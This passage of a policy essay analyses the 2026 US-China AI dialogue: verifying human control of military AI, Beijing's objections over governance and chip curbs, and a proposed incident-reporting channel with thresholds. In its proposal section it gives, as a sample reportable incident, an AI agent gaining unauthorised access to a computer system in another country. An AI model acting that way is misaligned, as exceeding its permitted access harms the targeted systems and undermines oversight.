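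Bessent's version would be hard to check even if both governments signed it. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm every strike. An outsider who saw a strike could not tell which had happened, or whether the commander had considered the machine's advice or simply accepted it. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work in practice. In 2024 Xi and President Biden made a narrower statement, that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

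Trump announced on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". This was a marked change from September, when he said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that he was "not looking to open it up" to China while America was ahead. But KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of the guardrails and did not say when the two countries would negotiate them.

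| Subject | Who has confirmed it? | What could the other side verify? |
|---|---|---|
| A regular AI dialogue | Both governments | Whether the meetings take place |
| A channel for AI incidents | Both governments, without public rules for its use | Whether someone answers, but not whether the other side reports every incident |
| Exchange of testing practices | Bessent, as an expectation | What it receives, but not what the other side leaves out |
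| A human role in major military actions | Bessent, while the Chinese account mentions human control in general | Almost nothing |
| Joint guardrails | Trump | Nothing until the guardrails have terms |
| A slower pace of AI development | Neither | There is no promise to verify |

### Beijing's objections

Beijing has publicly objected more to the terms of cooperation than to the idea of slowing down. A foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called the dialogue an "important pathway" in September, but he also wanted the United Nations to be central to a "fairer and more equitable" system of AI governance. The state-run Global Times had complained that Amodei's plan for pacing would exclude China from AI governance. A rule that American companies and officials wrote for themselves would not resolve either objection.

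The other complaint is about chips. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Beijing called this "economic coercion", according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*. The curbs gave Chinese officials another reason to suspect that Americans wanted a slowdown that preserved the American lead. Bessent added to that suspicion when he said that American laboratories had to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

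Washington may have sound security reasons for the restrictions, but announcing them just before a conciliatory meeting makes both acts harder to interpret. Beijing may not have seen a coordinated plan, although Jervis would expect it to. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that Chinese officials recognised divisions within the Trump administration as the cause of the latest curbs, which gave them a reason to preserve Xi's relationship with the president. That reading leaves room for cooperation but makes it depend on a president with two years left in office.

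### A first step for the incident channel

Like the 1963 hotline, the incident channel is useful to states that don't trust each other. It exposes both countries to little risk, so it easily satisfies Osgood's upper limit. The low risk also makes agreeing to it weak evidence of either government's intentions, since an insincere government would also want to hear about the other's accidents.

A state might be less willing to report its own AI accidents if it thinks its rival could exploit the information. In Chow (2026), *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, the former American diplomat Jeannette Chu argues that talks give Washington a view of China's successes and failures, and asks whether it would want to lose the ability to understand Chinese vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". A Chinese official who reads this has good reason to keep the next accident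 quiet, and so does an American official who assumes that Beijing thinks the same way.

Clear reporting rules would make a state's silence more informative. After the explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly until Swedish instruments had detected the radiation two days later. That September, states adopted a convention requiring them to give immediate notice of a nuclear accident that might release radiation of significance to another country. A state that kept quiet about such an accident would now clearly be in breach. The AI channel has no public equivalent of this threshold. As of 17 November, public statements also did not say who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

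The two governments could first agree on a few types of incident to report, such as an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to a computer system in the other country, and on a deadline of perhaps 24 hours after discovery. Each would name an office to answer messages and send a test message every month to check that the channel works. The United States could then send China a file on the Hugging Face attack and invite it to send an account of one comparable incident in return. The United States would give away little, because much of the information is already public.

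UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that the governments had scheduled another round of the dialogue for 27 November. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December. If the governments want a larger second step, they could let each side's technical experts question the other side's experts about the incident that other side reported. A government that had invented or softened its account would find this questioning much more uncomfortable than sending the file.
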